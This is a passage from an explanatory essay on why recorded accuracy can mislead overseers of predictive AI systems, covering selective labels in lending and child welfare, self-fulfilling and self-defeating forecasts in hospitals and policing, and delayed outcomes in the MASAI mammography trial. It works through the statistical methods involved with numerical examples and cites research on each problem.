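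These two can differ widely when the officer knows something the records omit. Suppose 200 self-employed applicants look identical on paper. In their interviews, 100 of them show the officer a signed contract for next year's work, which the application form has no field for. She approves those 100 and refuses the others. Four of the 100 default, so the model learns that applicants with these details have a 4% risk.

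If 26% of the applicants without a contract would have defaulted, the true risk for people with these details is (4 + 26) / 200, or 15%. If the contract was irrelevant and only 4% of them would have defaulted, the model is right. The bank's database is the same in both cases, so no calculation on it can show which is true.

The difference matters once the model takes over from the officer. It would rate all 200 applicants as 4% risks and approve them, including the ones she would have turned away. An ordinary test on past cases would not reveal the problem, because she approved those cases too. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, point out that the error rate measured on labelled cases can remain wrong even with unlimited data. Regulators may receive such figures too. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate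 level of accuracy, and Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that assessments based only on observed outcomes may be incorrect.

A model can also go wrong when the records are complete, if the outcome is never observed for some kinds of case. In New Hampshire, for example, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges never release such defendants, a model has no outcomes for them, so it extrapolates from defendants accused of other crimes.

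If neither problem is present, the bank can correct for the missing cases by reweighting the approved ones, a method called inverse probability weighting. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants are salaried and half are self-employed. The officer approves 450 of the salaried and 150 of the self-employed, and 15 in each group default. To represent all 500 applicants in their group, each approved self-employed applicant should count for 500 / 150, or about 3.3 applicants, and each approved salaried applicant for about 1.1. The estimated default rate for all 1,000 is then 6.7%, compared with 5% among those approved.

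The calculation assumes that the approved self-employed are typical of all self-employed applicants. If they are, statisticians call the missing outcomes "missing at random", given what is on record. The assumption would fail if the officer relied on a signed contract that nobody else saw. Liu and colleagues give interviews, free text and documents as examples of such "soft information". The assumption is more believable where a computer made the past decisions from recorded data alone, but a fixed cut-off creates the other problem, because people below it never get a loan.

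### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

One way to work around unrecorded information is to compare decision-makers, since a lenient loan officer might have approved an applicant whom a strict one refused. Suppose the bank assigns applications at random, and a lenient officer approves 800 of his 1,000 applicants. Of those 800 borrowers, 64 default. Random assignment makes his applicants similar to the strict officer's, so his files contain outcomes for the kinds of people she refused.

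Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used such differences to compare algorithms with people. Their method, which they call contraction, works like this when the bank applies it to an AI risk score:

1. Take the lenient colleague's 800 loans, all of which have outcomes.
2. Rank the borrowers by the AI score.
3. Remove the 200 with the highest predicted risk, as if the AI had refused them.
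4. Count the defaults among the remaining 600 and compare them with the strict officer's 30.

If 22 defaults remain, using the AI score would have produced fewer defaults than the strict officer's judgement at the same approval rate. If 40 remain, it would have produced more. The bank doesn't have to guess how refused applicants would have behaved, and the comparison can work even though both officers used information the AI lacks.

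Contraction has limits. The bank can't test an AI that would approve more than 80% of applicants, because nobody in its records was that lenient. If the most lenient officer handled only a few dozen applications, the result will be mostly noise. The lenient colleague had also rejected 200 applicants before the AI score was used. An AI working alone might have approved some of them, so the test makes the AI look better than it is if he was good at spotting bad risks that it would have missed.

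Random allocation matters most. If the lenient colleague works at a branch in a wealthy district, his low default rate is partly due to his applicants, and removing 200 of them doesn't make the rest comparable with hers.

Bail suits this method because courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm to predict what defendants would do if released. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Stricter judges drew their additional detainees from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than detaining the next-riskiest defendants in the algorithm's ranking.

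That pattern leaves a lot of room for improvement. If stricter judges had chosen their additional detainees by predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction in crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people. Or they could have jailed the same number and achieved a reduction 75.8% larger. (Court and police records are an imperfect measure of crime, but that is a separate difficulty.)

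These figures come from adding detentions to those ordered by lenient judges, so they rely mainly on people who were released. An algorithm that re-ranks every defendant is harder to evaluate, because it would release some people whom judges had jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues calculated a range of results for this algorithm. The least favourable estimate of its benefit amounts to assuming that every jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released, which is the same reasoning as in the bank's 43% figure.

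In a later study that also looked at New York City judges, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This doesn't show that an algorithm would predict better, because it could avoid the judges' mistakes and make others.

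### Turning the comparison into an estimate

Contraction compares an AI with people, but it doesn't provide the default rate for all applicants. Chen and colleagues try to obtain such quantities by treating the assignment of decision-makers as an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts a decision without otherwise being connected to the outcome. For the two loan officers, this requires three things:

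- The officers must differ in how readily they approve similar applicants.
- Which officer an applicant gets must be unrelated to how risky the applicant is, among people with the same recorded details.
- The officer must affect the recorded outcome only through the decision to approve or refuse.

The officers in the example meet all three conditions if the bank really allocates applications at random and the officers don't treat borrowers differently after approval. The estimate for two officers is then

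(defaults per applicant, lenient − defaults per applicant, strict) / (approval rate, lenient − approval rate, strict).

The lenient colleague approves 80% of applicants and has 64 defaults per 1,000 applicants, while the strict officer approves 60% and has 30. Dividing the difference in defaults by the difference in approvals gives (6.4% − 3%) / (80% − 60%) = 17%, or 34 additional defaults per 200 additional approvals.

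Per 1,000 applicants, the colleague makes 200 extra loans and has 34 extra defaults, or 17%. If he approves everyone she would approve, 17% is the default rate of the borderline applicants, whose loans depend on which officer they get. That rate is already useful to a bank considering whether to become slightly more lenient.

To apply the 17% to all applicants, the bank has to make a much stronger assumption, roughly that the unrecorded features that make an applicant riskier are unrelated to how much the choice of officer affects that applicant's chance of approval. In lending, the two are almost certainly related, because both officers approve the obviously good applicants, refuse the hopeless ones, and disagree about those in the middle.

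This assumption requires a 53% default rate among the 200 applicants whom both officers refuse, and the records contain no evidence for that rate. For 170 of 1,000 applicants to default, those 200 would have to account for 106 defaults, on top of the 30 and the 34 already counted. Chen and colleagues prove that their formula is correct if and only if the assumption holds, and they consider the conditions for a single exact answer overly strong.

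When the assumption fails, they calculate bounds instead. Only 200 outcomes are missing from the lenient colleague's files, so the default rate for his applicants lies between 6.4% and 26.4%. Applicants were allocated randomly, so the same range applies to the strict officer's applicants. It is half as wide as the range from her own files.

| Method | What the bank must assume | Default rate if everyone were approved |
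|---|---|---|
| Use the strict officer's observed rate | The refused would default as often as the approved | 5% |
| Reweight by type of employment | The officer used nothing relevant that is not on record | 6.7% |
| Bounds from the strict officer | Nothing about the refused | 3% to 43% |
| Bounds from both officers | Random allocation of applicants | 6.4% to 26.4% |
| Instrumental variable, single figure | Random allocation, and no link between hidden risk and the effect of the officer | 17% |

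The lenient colleague's files cast doubt on the first two rows. If the allocation was random, and leaving chance aside, the strict officer's observed 5% cannot be the rate for all applicants, because it falls below the range from both officers. The reweighted 6.7% is only just inside that range, and it could be right only if nearly all of the 200 applicants whom even the lenient colleague refused would have repaid.

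All of these comparisons depend on decision-makers who disagree. If one AI system decides every application by the same cut-off, nobody more lenient approves some of the applicants it refuses, so their outcomes stay unknown. Wei cites a result by Kilbertus and colleagues that such a cut-off may prevent later policies from ever becoming as good as they could be, and that some randomness, such as approving a few applicants by lottery, can avoid this. A bank that replaces twenty officers with one model may get more consistent decisions but lose its best evidence about the people it refuses.

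### Comparing algorithms whose error rates are unknown

Wide bounds can still be enough to answer a practical question. A regulator often wants to know whether a better algorithm exists, rather than the exact error rate of the current one. If the regulator tests two algorithms on 1,000 past applicants, 400 of whom have no outcome, each algorithm's error rate is uncertain by 40 percentage points.

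But the two algorithms make the same decision for most applicants, and wherever they agree, a hidden outcome affects both equally. Suppose they disagree about 100 applicants with known outcomes, and the proposed algorithm is right about 80 of them. The current algorithm is right about the other 20, so the proposed one makes 60 fewer errors in this group. Suppose they also disagree about 40 applicants whose outcomes are unknown. Even if the current algorithm is right about all 40, the proposed one still makes 20 fewer errors overall.

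Liu and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to two groups of people, and to fairness as well as accuracy. Part of their motivation is American employment law, under which a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well. They call an algorithm's performance part of the "frontier" if no other algorithm does better on accuracy for either group, or on fairness, without doing worse on another of these three measures.

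Their strongest results hold without any assumption about why outcomes are missing. They apply to yes-or-no outcomes, when accuracy is measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by the gap between the two groups' rates of positive decisions. This fairness measure doesn't depend on outcomes, so only accuracy is uncertain.

The test fills in each missing outcome as if the current algorithm had been right, which is the assumption most favorable to it. If the algorithm still falls short of the frontier, a better one exists whatever the missing outcomes are. Liu and colleagues show how to construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and at least as fair in every possible case.

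The regulator learns much less from a pass. It means only that some set of hidden outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier, and the real outcomes may be quite different. Without further assumptions, the regulator can't determine the algorithm's actual error rate or where the frontier lies. The method also requires observed successes and failures among every kind of applicant, so it doesn't cover kinds the bank never approves.

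The frontier can be determined exactly, and for other measures of accuracy and fairness too, if outcomes are missing at random and everyone's outcome had some chance of being observed. But reweighting needs the same assumptions, and unrecorded interviews undermine them here too. The work is also preliminary, and Liu and colleagues are still developing the statistical test for the version without these assumptions, along with software and applications to real data.

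### Families that nobody visits

Selective labels affect oversight of child-welfare screening, where a missed case can be far worse than a lost customer. When somebody reports suspected abuse or neglect to a hotline, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the call, which sends a social worker to investigate. If the call worker screens it out, nobody visits the family, so the agency doesn't learn what a visit would have found.

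An agency usually discovers that an investigation was unnecessary, because the social worker finds little cause for concern. It may not discover that it left a child in danger by failing to investigate. If a neighbour or teacher notices, they may call again, but until then the agency hears nothing, just as it would if the child were safe. An agency that learned only from visible mistakes would therefore learn to investigate less, moving, as in lending, towards the decision that produces no outcomes to learn from.

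De-Arteaga and colleagues studied this problem in 2018 with records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose hotline received more than 15,000 calls a year. The data covered 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014, with over 800 pieces of information on each referral. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from home within 730 days of the call. The researchers could see this outcome only for calls that workers had screened in.

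Comparing lenient and strict workers would not help with families whom every worker screens out. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose borrowing the missing labels from the workers themselves:

1. Train a model to predict whether workers will screen in a call. Every call has a decision, so no labels are missing here.
2. Find the screened-out calls to which this model gives less than a 5% chance of being screened in.
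3. Record these calls as having had no removal, on the assumption that workers who almost always agree are right.
4. Train the risk model on these calls together with the calls that have real outcomes.

On the county's real data, this made little difference. The model could predict few of the screened-out calls with such confidence, and the ordinary risk model already gave those calls fairly low scores. The researchers then built a partly artificial version of the data, in which they made the calls that workers would confidently screen out harmless. The ordinary model overestimated the risk of many of these calls, and tests on calls with real outcomes did not reveal the error. Borrowing the workers' labels corrected it.

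So borrowing labels can repair a serious error if the workers' shared judgement is correct. The researchers made it correct in the artificial data, but nobody knows whether it is correct for real families.

Nobody directly observes whether workers would agree about a call, because each call has only one worker, and workers on night or weekend shifts may receive quite different calls. In a later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) address this by estimating how much each worker's past decisions influence a prediction. They infer that workers are consistent if a confident prediction rests on the decisions of many workers, but not if it rests on those of one or two.

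They also found that workers treated some families as high-risk when a model trained on removals did not. Some children need help even though removal would be the wrong response, and the visit itself may lower the risk. Adding the workers' consistent decisions to the training labels supplied knowledge that the recorded outcome lacked and made the model significantly more precise for these families.

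Experts can also be consistently wrong, and the 2021 paper acknowledges that the observed data alone cannot rule this out. If every loan officer at a bank refuses self-employed applicants out of prejudice, the method records those applicants as defaulters, and the next model learns to predict that self-employed people will default. In the example of the two loan officers above, the method could record as defaulters all 200 applicants whom even the lenient officer refused. That would put the overall default rate at 26.4%, the top of the possible range.

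The officers would be unlikely to notice, because people who see no outcomes tend to trust a model that agrees with them, as Lu and Yin found. De-Arteaga and colleagues hoped in 2018 that such agreement would help build trust in the model, and it probably would, even if the officers were wrong.

As a partial safeguard, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the borrowed labels occur at equal rates across demographic groups. A large difference is a reason to look more closely, but it might reflect a real difference in risk. Equal rates don't prove the labels are right, because call workers can misjudge families of every background in the same way.

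## What if acting on a prediction changes the outcome?

A hospital learns what happened to nearly all of its patients, so it rarely has the bank's problem with refused applicants. But its staff act on predictions, and the records only show what happened after they acted. The intervention effect is the change in the outcome caused by acting on a prediction.

Acting on a prediction can make its track record misleading in two ways. A warning may be self-defeating: staff respond by preventing the event, and the warning then looks like a false alarm. A pessimistic forecast may be self-fulfilling if it leads staff to give less care, because the patient may then do worse and make the forecast look accurate.

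### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate under ordinary care. An AI system flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Its precision, the share of flagged patients who deteriorate, is 80 / 200, or 40%. Its recall, the share of deteriorating patients whom it flags, is 80 / 100, or 80%.

Staff now start giving extra treatment to everyone the system flags, and the treatment saves half of the 80.

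| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Staff treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and deteriorates | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged and stays well | 120 | 160 |
| Not flagged and deteriorates | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged and stays well | 780 | 780 |
| Recorded precision | 40% | 20% |
| Recorded recall | 80% | 67% |

The system predicts as well as before, and 40 patients are better off because of it. Recorded recall falls even though the system misses the same 20 patients, because 40 of the patients it flagged no longer count as cases. If the treatment saved all 80, recorded precision and recall would both be zero.

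An overseer who sees only the right-hand column can't tell this system from a bad one. A poorer system could produce the same four counts in a healthier group of 1,000 patients, of whom only 60 would deteriorate, if it flagged 200 patients, including 40 of the 60, and the treatment had no effect. The hospital should keep the first system and probably drop the second.

In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this problem with a model whose real performance never changed. When the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, recorded recall was off by about 40% of its true value and recorded precision by about 65%. They warn that a hospital might respond to these errors by updating or abandoning a model that works.

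One common measure, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, is the same in both columns, at 780 / 800, or 97.5%. Ansari and colleagues show that this holds as long as the system affects care only through its alerts. The share would change if nurses neglected the 800 unflagged patients to look after the flagged ones. It is also a weak test of skill, because 90% of patients would stay well anyway.

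### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

The opposite case is more dangerous because the system's record may improve. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A hospital gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It decides to treat only those with the best chance of living another six months, using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts a lower chance of survival for them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

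Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. If everyone gets radiotherapy, 40 of the fast group and 60 of the slow group survive for six months. Without it, only 20 of the fast group survive, but still 60 of the slow group. Using records from when everyone was treated, the model correctly predicts survival rates of 40% and 60%. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%. The fast group goes without radiotherapy, and 20 more patients die within six months than if everyone had been treated.

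A common measure of such a model is the area under the curve, or AUC. Here it is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC rises from 0.60 under the old policy to 0.71 under the new one because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened. An overseer who watched this figure would see the rise as a success for the developer.

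Giving less treatment to people with a poor prognosis is an ordinary medical policy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid over-treating patients who are unlikely to benefit. This example shows that the conditions for such a loop exist, not that the score does harm. In their numerical experiments, treatment effects of ordinary size produced some harmful models whose AUC rose, in some cases by more than 0.1.

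They also work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting, where a yes-or-no feature divides patients into two groups, the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Whom the hospital now treats | Whom it treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
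| Patients with good prospects | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with good prospects | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

The hospital alert belongs in the top row, with a falling AUC, and the radiotherapy model belongs in the bottom row, with a rising AUC. The same change in AUC can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on what doctors did before. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, for reasons they only partly record, and the theory does not yet cover that situation.

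Calibration is more informative. A forecast is calibrated if, among patients given a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. In the radiotherapy example, only 20% of the fast group survive after the change, so a calibration check would detect a problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after launch has changed nobody's chances. Doctors either treat each group as before or have changed treatment only where it makes no difference. An overseer who requires a model to stay calibrated after launch would therefore reject any model that changes outcomes.

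If nothing else has changed, the direction of the calibration error shows whether the system helped. Flagged patients in the alert example deteriorated less often than predicted, while the radiotherapy patients died more often than predicted. Usually, though, something else has changed too. The hospital may have hired more nurses or admitted sicker patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also find that guidance from American and European medical regulators focuses mainly on monitoring predictive performance. According to their results, such monitoring cannot protect patients from harmful self-fulfilling models.

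### Treatment that is already in the records

The intervention that changes an outcome can come from people instead of the AI system. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die and rated those with asthma as low-risk. The asthma patients in the hospital records had done well because they had received intensive care. The model was right about what happened under that care. But if a hospital had used the ratings to decide who could do without intensive care, it would have removed the care that made the ratings true. A test on past patients would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had received the care too.

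A model can also appear to predict something clinicians already suspect, because its inputs include their actions. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for this problem in the Epic sepsis model, a warning system that hundreds of American hospitals have used. The model updates a risk score every 20 minutes, and one of its inputs is whether the patient has received antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics for suspected sepsis therefore raises the score.

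The researchers used 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis stays, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers treated the earliest such order as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis, and counted only the scores from before that order.

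| Scores counted | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model seemed to perform well over the whole hospital stay, but it ranked patients no better than chance in the period when a warning would have given clinicians new information.

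Some of this drop comes from having less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model, rather than from copying the clinicians. Kamran and colleagues tested this by building a simple model that used vital signs and patient history but no clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 before treatment, compared with a fall from 0.62 to 0.47 for Epic's model. More than half of the drop in Epic's model may therefore be due to the harder task. Whatever the cause, a warning that arrives after the doctor has acted is of little use. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study in two county emergency departments, found that alerts preceded sepsis by a median of 0 minutes.

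Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the site. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, though more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

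These results are much better, but they can also be self-fulfilling. The study counts a patient as having sepsis only if they have failing organs, a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics for a patient with failing organs, the patient now counts as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. If the alert had not influenced the doctor, it might have counted as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate the model's accuracy, but they point out that recorded sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels and that all four systems had already been using the first version's alerts. The stable rates are reassuring but not conclusive, because alerts could add some sepsis labels and prevent other cases, leaving the total unchanged.

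### Retraining on altered outcomes

A hospital that sees precision fall from 40% to 20% may retrain its model on the latest records. Suppose the 200 flagged patients have similar records, and 40 of them deteriorated despite the extra treatment. The new model learns a 20% risk for this group. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30%, such patients no longer trigger one. The next year, 80 of 200 similar patients deteriorate without the extra treatment, and retraining restores the 40% estimate and the alerts. Each model's estimate is correct for its training data but wrong once the model is in use, because the estimate determines whether patients get the extra treatment.

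ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a study in which Vaid and colleagues simulated retraining with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) after one round of retraining. When a hospital used a model for kidney injury and then trained a new one to predict deaths, the new model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Two models in use at the same time reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

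The effect sizes in this simulation depend on the researchers' assumptions about how clinicians respond and how well treatment works, but the mechanism operates as long as some treatments succeed. Vaid, in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, recommends that hospitals track which patients the predictions affected. Without that record, a developer can't distinguish patients who were never in danger from those the alert saved.

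### Stable models and optimal models

The general theory of such loops has the name performative prediction, from a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe it as studying when predictive performance becomes stable or optimal over successive deployments. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model is in use. Here, the data depend on the model. Write D(m) for the data that arise once model m is in use. The risk that matters is then

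risk(m) = average error of m on D(m).

A model m is stable if no other model would have a lower average error on D(m), the data that m produces when it is used, so retraining on that data gives m back. A model is optimal if no other model would have a lower average error when each is tested on the data it would itself produce.

Suppose a model forecasts the share of patients on a ward who will deteriorate, and staff take more care when the forecast is higher. If the forecast is p, the true share is 12% − 0.5 × p. The first model, trained before anyone acted on forecasts, forecasts 12%, and 6% deteriorate. After retraining, it forecasts 6%, staff take less care, and 9% deteriorate. Further retraining gives forecasts of 9%, 7.5% and 8.25%, which converge on 8%. A forecast of 8% is stable because 12% − 0.5 × 8% = 8%.

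Retraining settles here because each error is half the size of the last, with the opposite sign. If the true share is a − b × p, where p is the prediction and b is positive, each round of retraining multiplies the error by −b. The forecasts settle if b is below 1, meaning that the staff's response to a one-point rise in the prediction lowers the true share by less than one point. If b is exactly 1, the forecasts swing back and forth without settling. An alert threshold has a similar effect even when the average response is mild, because a small change in the predicted risk can switch treatment on or off for a whole group, as it did with the 30% rule.

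The stable forecast of 8% is accurate, but it doesn't minimize error, measured as the average squared difference between the forecast and each patient's outcome (1 for deterioration, 0 for none). Its error is 0.074. The optimal forecast is 18.5%, which alarms the staff so much that only 2.75% of patients deteriorate. This forecast overstates the risk nearly sevenfold, but its error is only 0.052 because outcomes are easier to predict when almost everyone stays well.

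The exaggeration happens to help patients on this ward, but that is luck. In the radiotherapy example, a model retrained after the change would predict 20% survival for fast-growing tumours and 60% for slow ones. The hospital would keep treating the same kinds of patients and the predictions would come true, so the model is stable. It also has the lowest possible squared error under the hospital's treatment rule, because deaths are easier to predict when treatment no longer prevents some of them. The new data don't show that the change led to 20 fewer survivors. So a developer who finds that retraining no longer changes the model, or even that no model could predict better, still doesn't know whether patients are better off.

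### When the record confirms the forecast

Predictive policing can create a feedback loop even if it has no effect on crime. Police records contain the offences that police hear about, and police find more of some offences, such as drug possession, where they patrol more. Suppose two districts have the same number of drug offences. Last year, by chance, the police sent six patrol cars to the north and four to the south, and each car recorded 10 offences. The model's data therefore contain 60 offences in the north and 40 in the south.

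If the police allocate ten cars in proportion to the forecast, they again send six to the north and four to the south, record 60 and 40 offences, and the forecast looks perfect every year. If they send all ten to the north because its forecast is higher, they record 100 offences there and none in the south, and next year's model will favour the north even more strongly. Either way, the police won't learn from more years of data that the districts are the same.

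The police see little of what happens where they don't go, just as a bank sees little of what happens to the applicants it refuses. Patrols may also deter offenders, which would lower the real number of offences in the north while the recorded number stays high. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Ground(less) Truth* that a decision can affect the outcome people care about and the recorded stand-in for it in different ways. Their example is a medical programme that improves patients' health but also raises the cost of their care. A model that uses cost to measure need would score these patients as sicker than before, even though their health had improved. The policing loop should be weaker for burglary, because victims often report it themselves.

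Websites have a similar problem. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, imagine a search engine that has learned that news pages get many clicks. It features pages it predicts to be news, people click on them because they are prominent, and the clicks raise the prediction further.

One proposed method can detect such feedback loops without knowing how they arise. The operator adds a small random number to each published prediction and checks whether later predictions change with it. The random number has no connection to anything else, so if adding 1 point today raises tomorrow's predictions by an average of 0.3 points, the system must be influencing its own inputs. If the added numbers are small, the method needs many cases, because other things also change the predictions. A police force could test its crime forecasts this way by adjusting them for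 randomly chosen districts. The test would show whether the forecasts affect later forecasts, but not how much crime each district really has.

### What would have to be measured instead

An overseer may want to know whether a system's predictions would have been right if nobody had acted on them, or whether people do better because of the system. She can't determine either from the accuracy recorded while the system is in use.

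For the accuracy of the predictions, she needs the outcome without the intervention, which for treated patients nobody observes. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the effect of the treatment. In the alert example, staff treat 200 of the 1,000 patients, and treatment lowers their rate of deterioration by 20 percentage points, from 80 in 200 to 40 in 200. Across all patients, the system therefore lowers the rate by 4 points. The correction is

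true precision = recorded precision + (reduction across all patients / share flagged),

or 20% + 4% / 20% = 40%. The true recall comes out at 80% by a similar calculation.

The arithmetic is easy, but the hospital has to estimate the 20-point effect. If it estimated only 10 points, it would calculate a true precision of 30% and might think the model had gotten worse. To estimate the effect from ordinary records, the hospital has to compare treated patients with similar untreated ones, and unrecorded information can distort that comparison, as it does in lending. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that no test can confirm that the comparison is fair. Their correction also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient or visit.

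Developers can instead build a model that predicts the outcome under each available treatment. British family doctors use a risk score called QRISK to decide whether to offer a patient a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The threshold is a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years. *Making predictions under interventions* points out that such a score does not estimate how much the drug would lower that risk. With a model that predicted the effect of treatment, staff at the radiotherapy clinic would have seen which patients they were helping, and staff at the pneumonia hospital might have learned that asthma patients did well only with intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends training these models on randomised trials, or on ordinary records with suitable adjustments.

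A randomised trial gives the best evidence of the effect of using the system. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers see the predictions and comparing how all their patients do. If 60 in 1,000 patients deteriorate with the alerts and 100 in 1,000 without them, using the system prevents 40 cases per 1,000 patients, and the hospital doesn't need to know what would have happened to any particular patient.

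But such a trial doesn't show how accurate the alerts are. The system might flag 80 of the 100 patients in danger, with a treatment that saves half of them, or flag 50, with a treatment that saves four in five. Both would save 40 patients. The alerts might even be poor and help only by reminding staff to check on everyone more often. Nor does a disappointing result show that the predictions are bad, since good predictions achieve nothing if doctors distrust them or have no effective treatment to offer. The trial also measures the combined effect of the system, staff and treatments, so the result may not carry over to a hospital where these differ.

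The dispute over Epic's first sepsis model is partly about this difference. Asked about the Michigan findings, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and published positive effects on patient outcomes. The Michigan findings and Epic's reply could both be true, because a model that only reflects a doctor's suspicion might still speed up treatment by alerting the nurse or the pharmacist. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the model did not get antibiotics to sepsis patients any sooner.

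A trial can also help measure accuracy if the system silently scores the patients whose caregivers see no alerts. The hospital can then compare those scores with outcomes that the alerts did not affect. Silent scoring is harder to arrange once hospitals depend on a system, so Wong and colleagues could not test both sepsis models this way. Even with silent scoring, ordinary care still affects the outcomes. In a trial of the pneumonia model, for example, doctors without access to it would still have sent asthma patients to intensive care, and its low risk scores for them would have looked correct.

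## What if outcomes come late, rarely or with much noise?

An overseer may learn little from outcomes even if she sees the outcome of every case and nobody has changed those outcomes by acting on a prediction. Outcomes can arrive years after the decisions that led to them. The failures she worries about most may be rare. Luck may also affect results so much that a good system and a bad one have similar records. Collecting more cases reduces the effect of luck and eventually reveals rare failures, but it doesn't make outcomes arrive sooner.

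### Cancers that appear after an all-clear

If a radiologist reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and recalls a healthy woman, further tests usually reveal the mistake within weeks. If the radiologist misses a tumour, the mistake may go undiscovered until the woman notices a lump or attends her next screening, which in Sweden is usually one and a half to two years later. A cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round is called an interval cancer.

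*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which tested how AI support affects the number of interval cancers. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

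| Date | Stage of the trial |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The first women join |
| December 2022 | The last women join |
| August 2023 | The researchers publish early results on cancers found at screening |
| December 2024 | The last women complete two years of follow-up |
| January 2026 | The researchers publish the results on interval cancers |

The main result therefore came out about three years after the last woman joined and nearly five years after the first. The early results covered 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. Lund University's *AI-supported breast cancer screening* describes a second report, which covered almost all the women. In that report, screening found 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without it, and radiologists had 44% less reading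 to do with AI support.

These figures couldn't show how many cancers the radiologists had missed. Sensitivity, another word for recall, is

cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

The researchers knew soon after each screening whether it had detected a cancer, but they had to wait two years to count the interval cancers. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so sensitivity was 80.5% (338 of 420 cancers) with AI support and 73.8% (262 of 355) without it.

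Sensitivity can rise even if AI support prevents no interval cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / 431, or 78.4%, because radiologists found more tumours at screening. Some of those extra tumours may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. The researchers therefore made interval cancers their main outcome.

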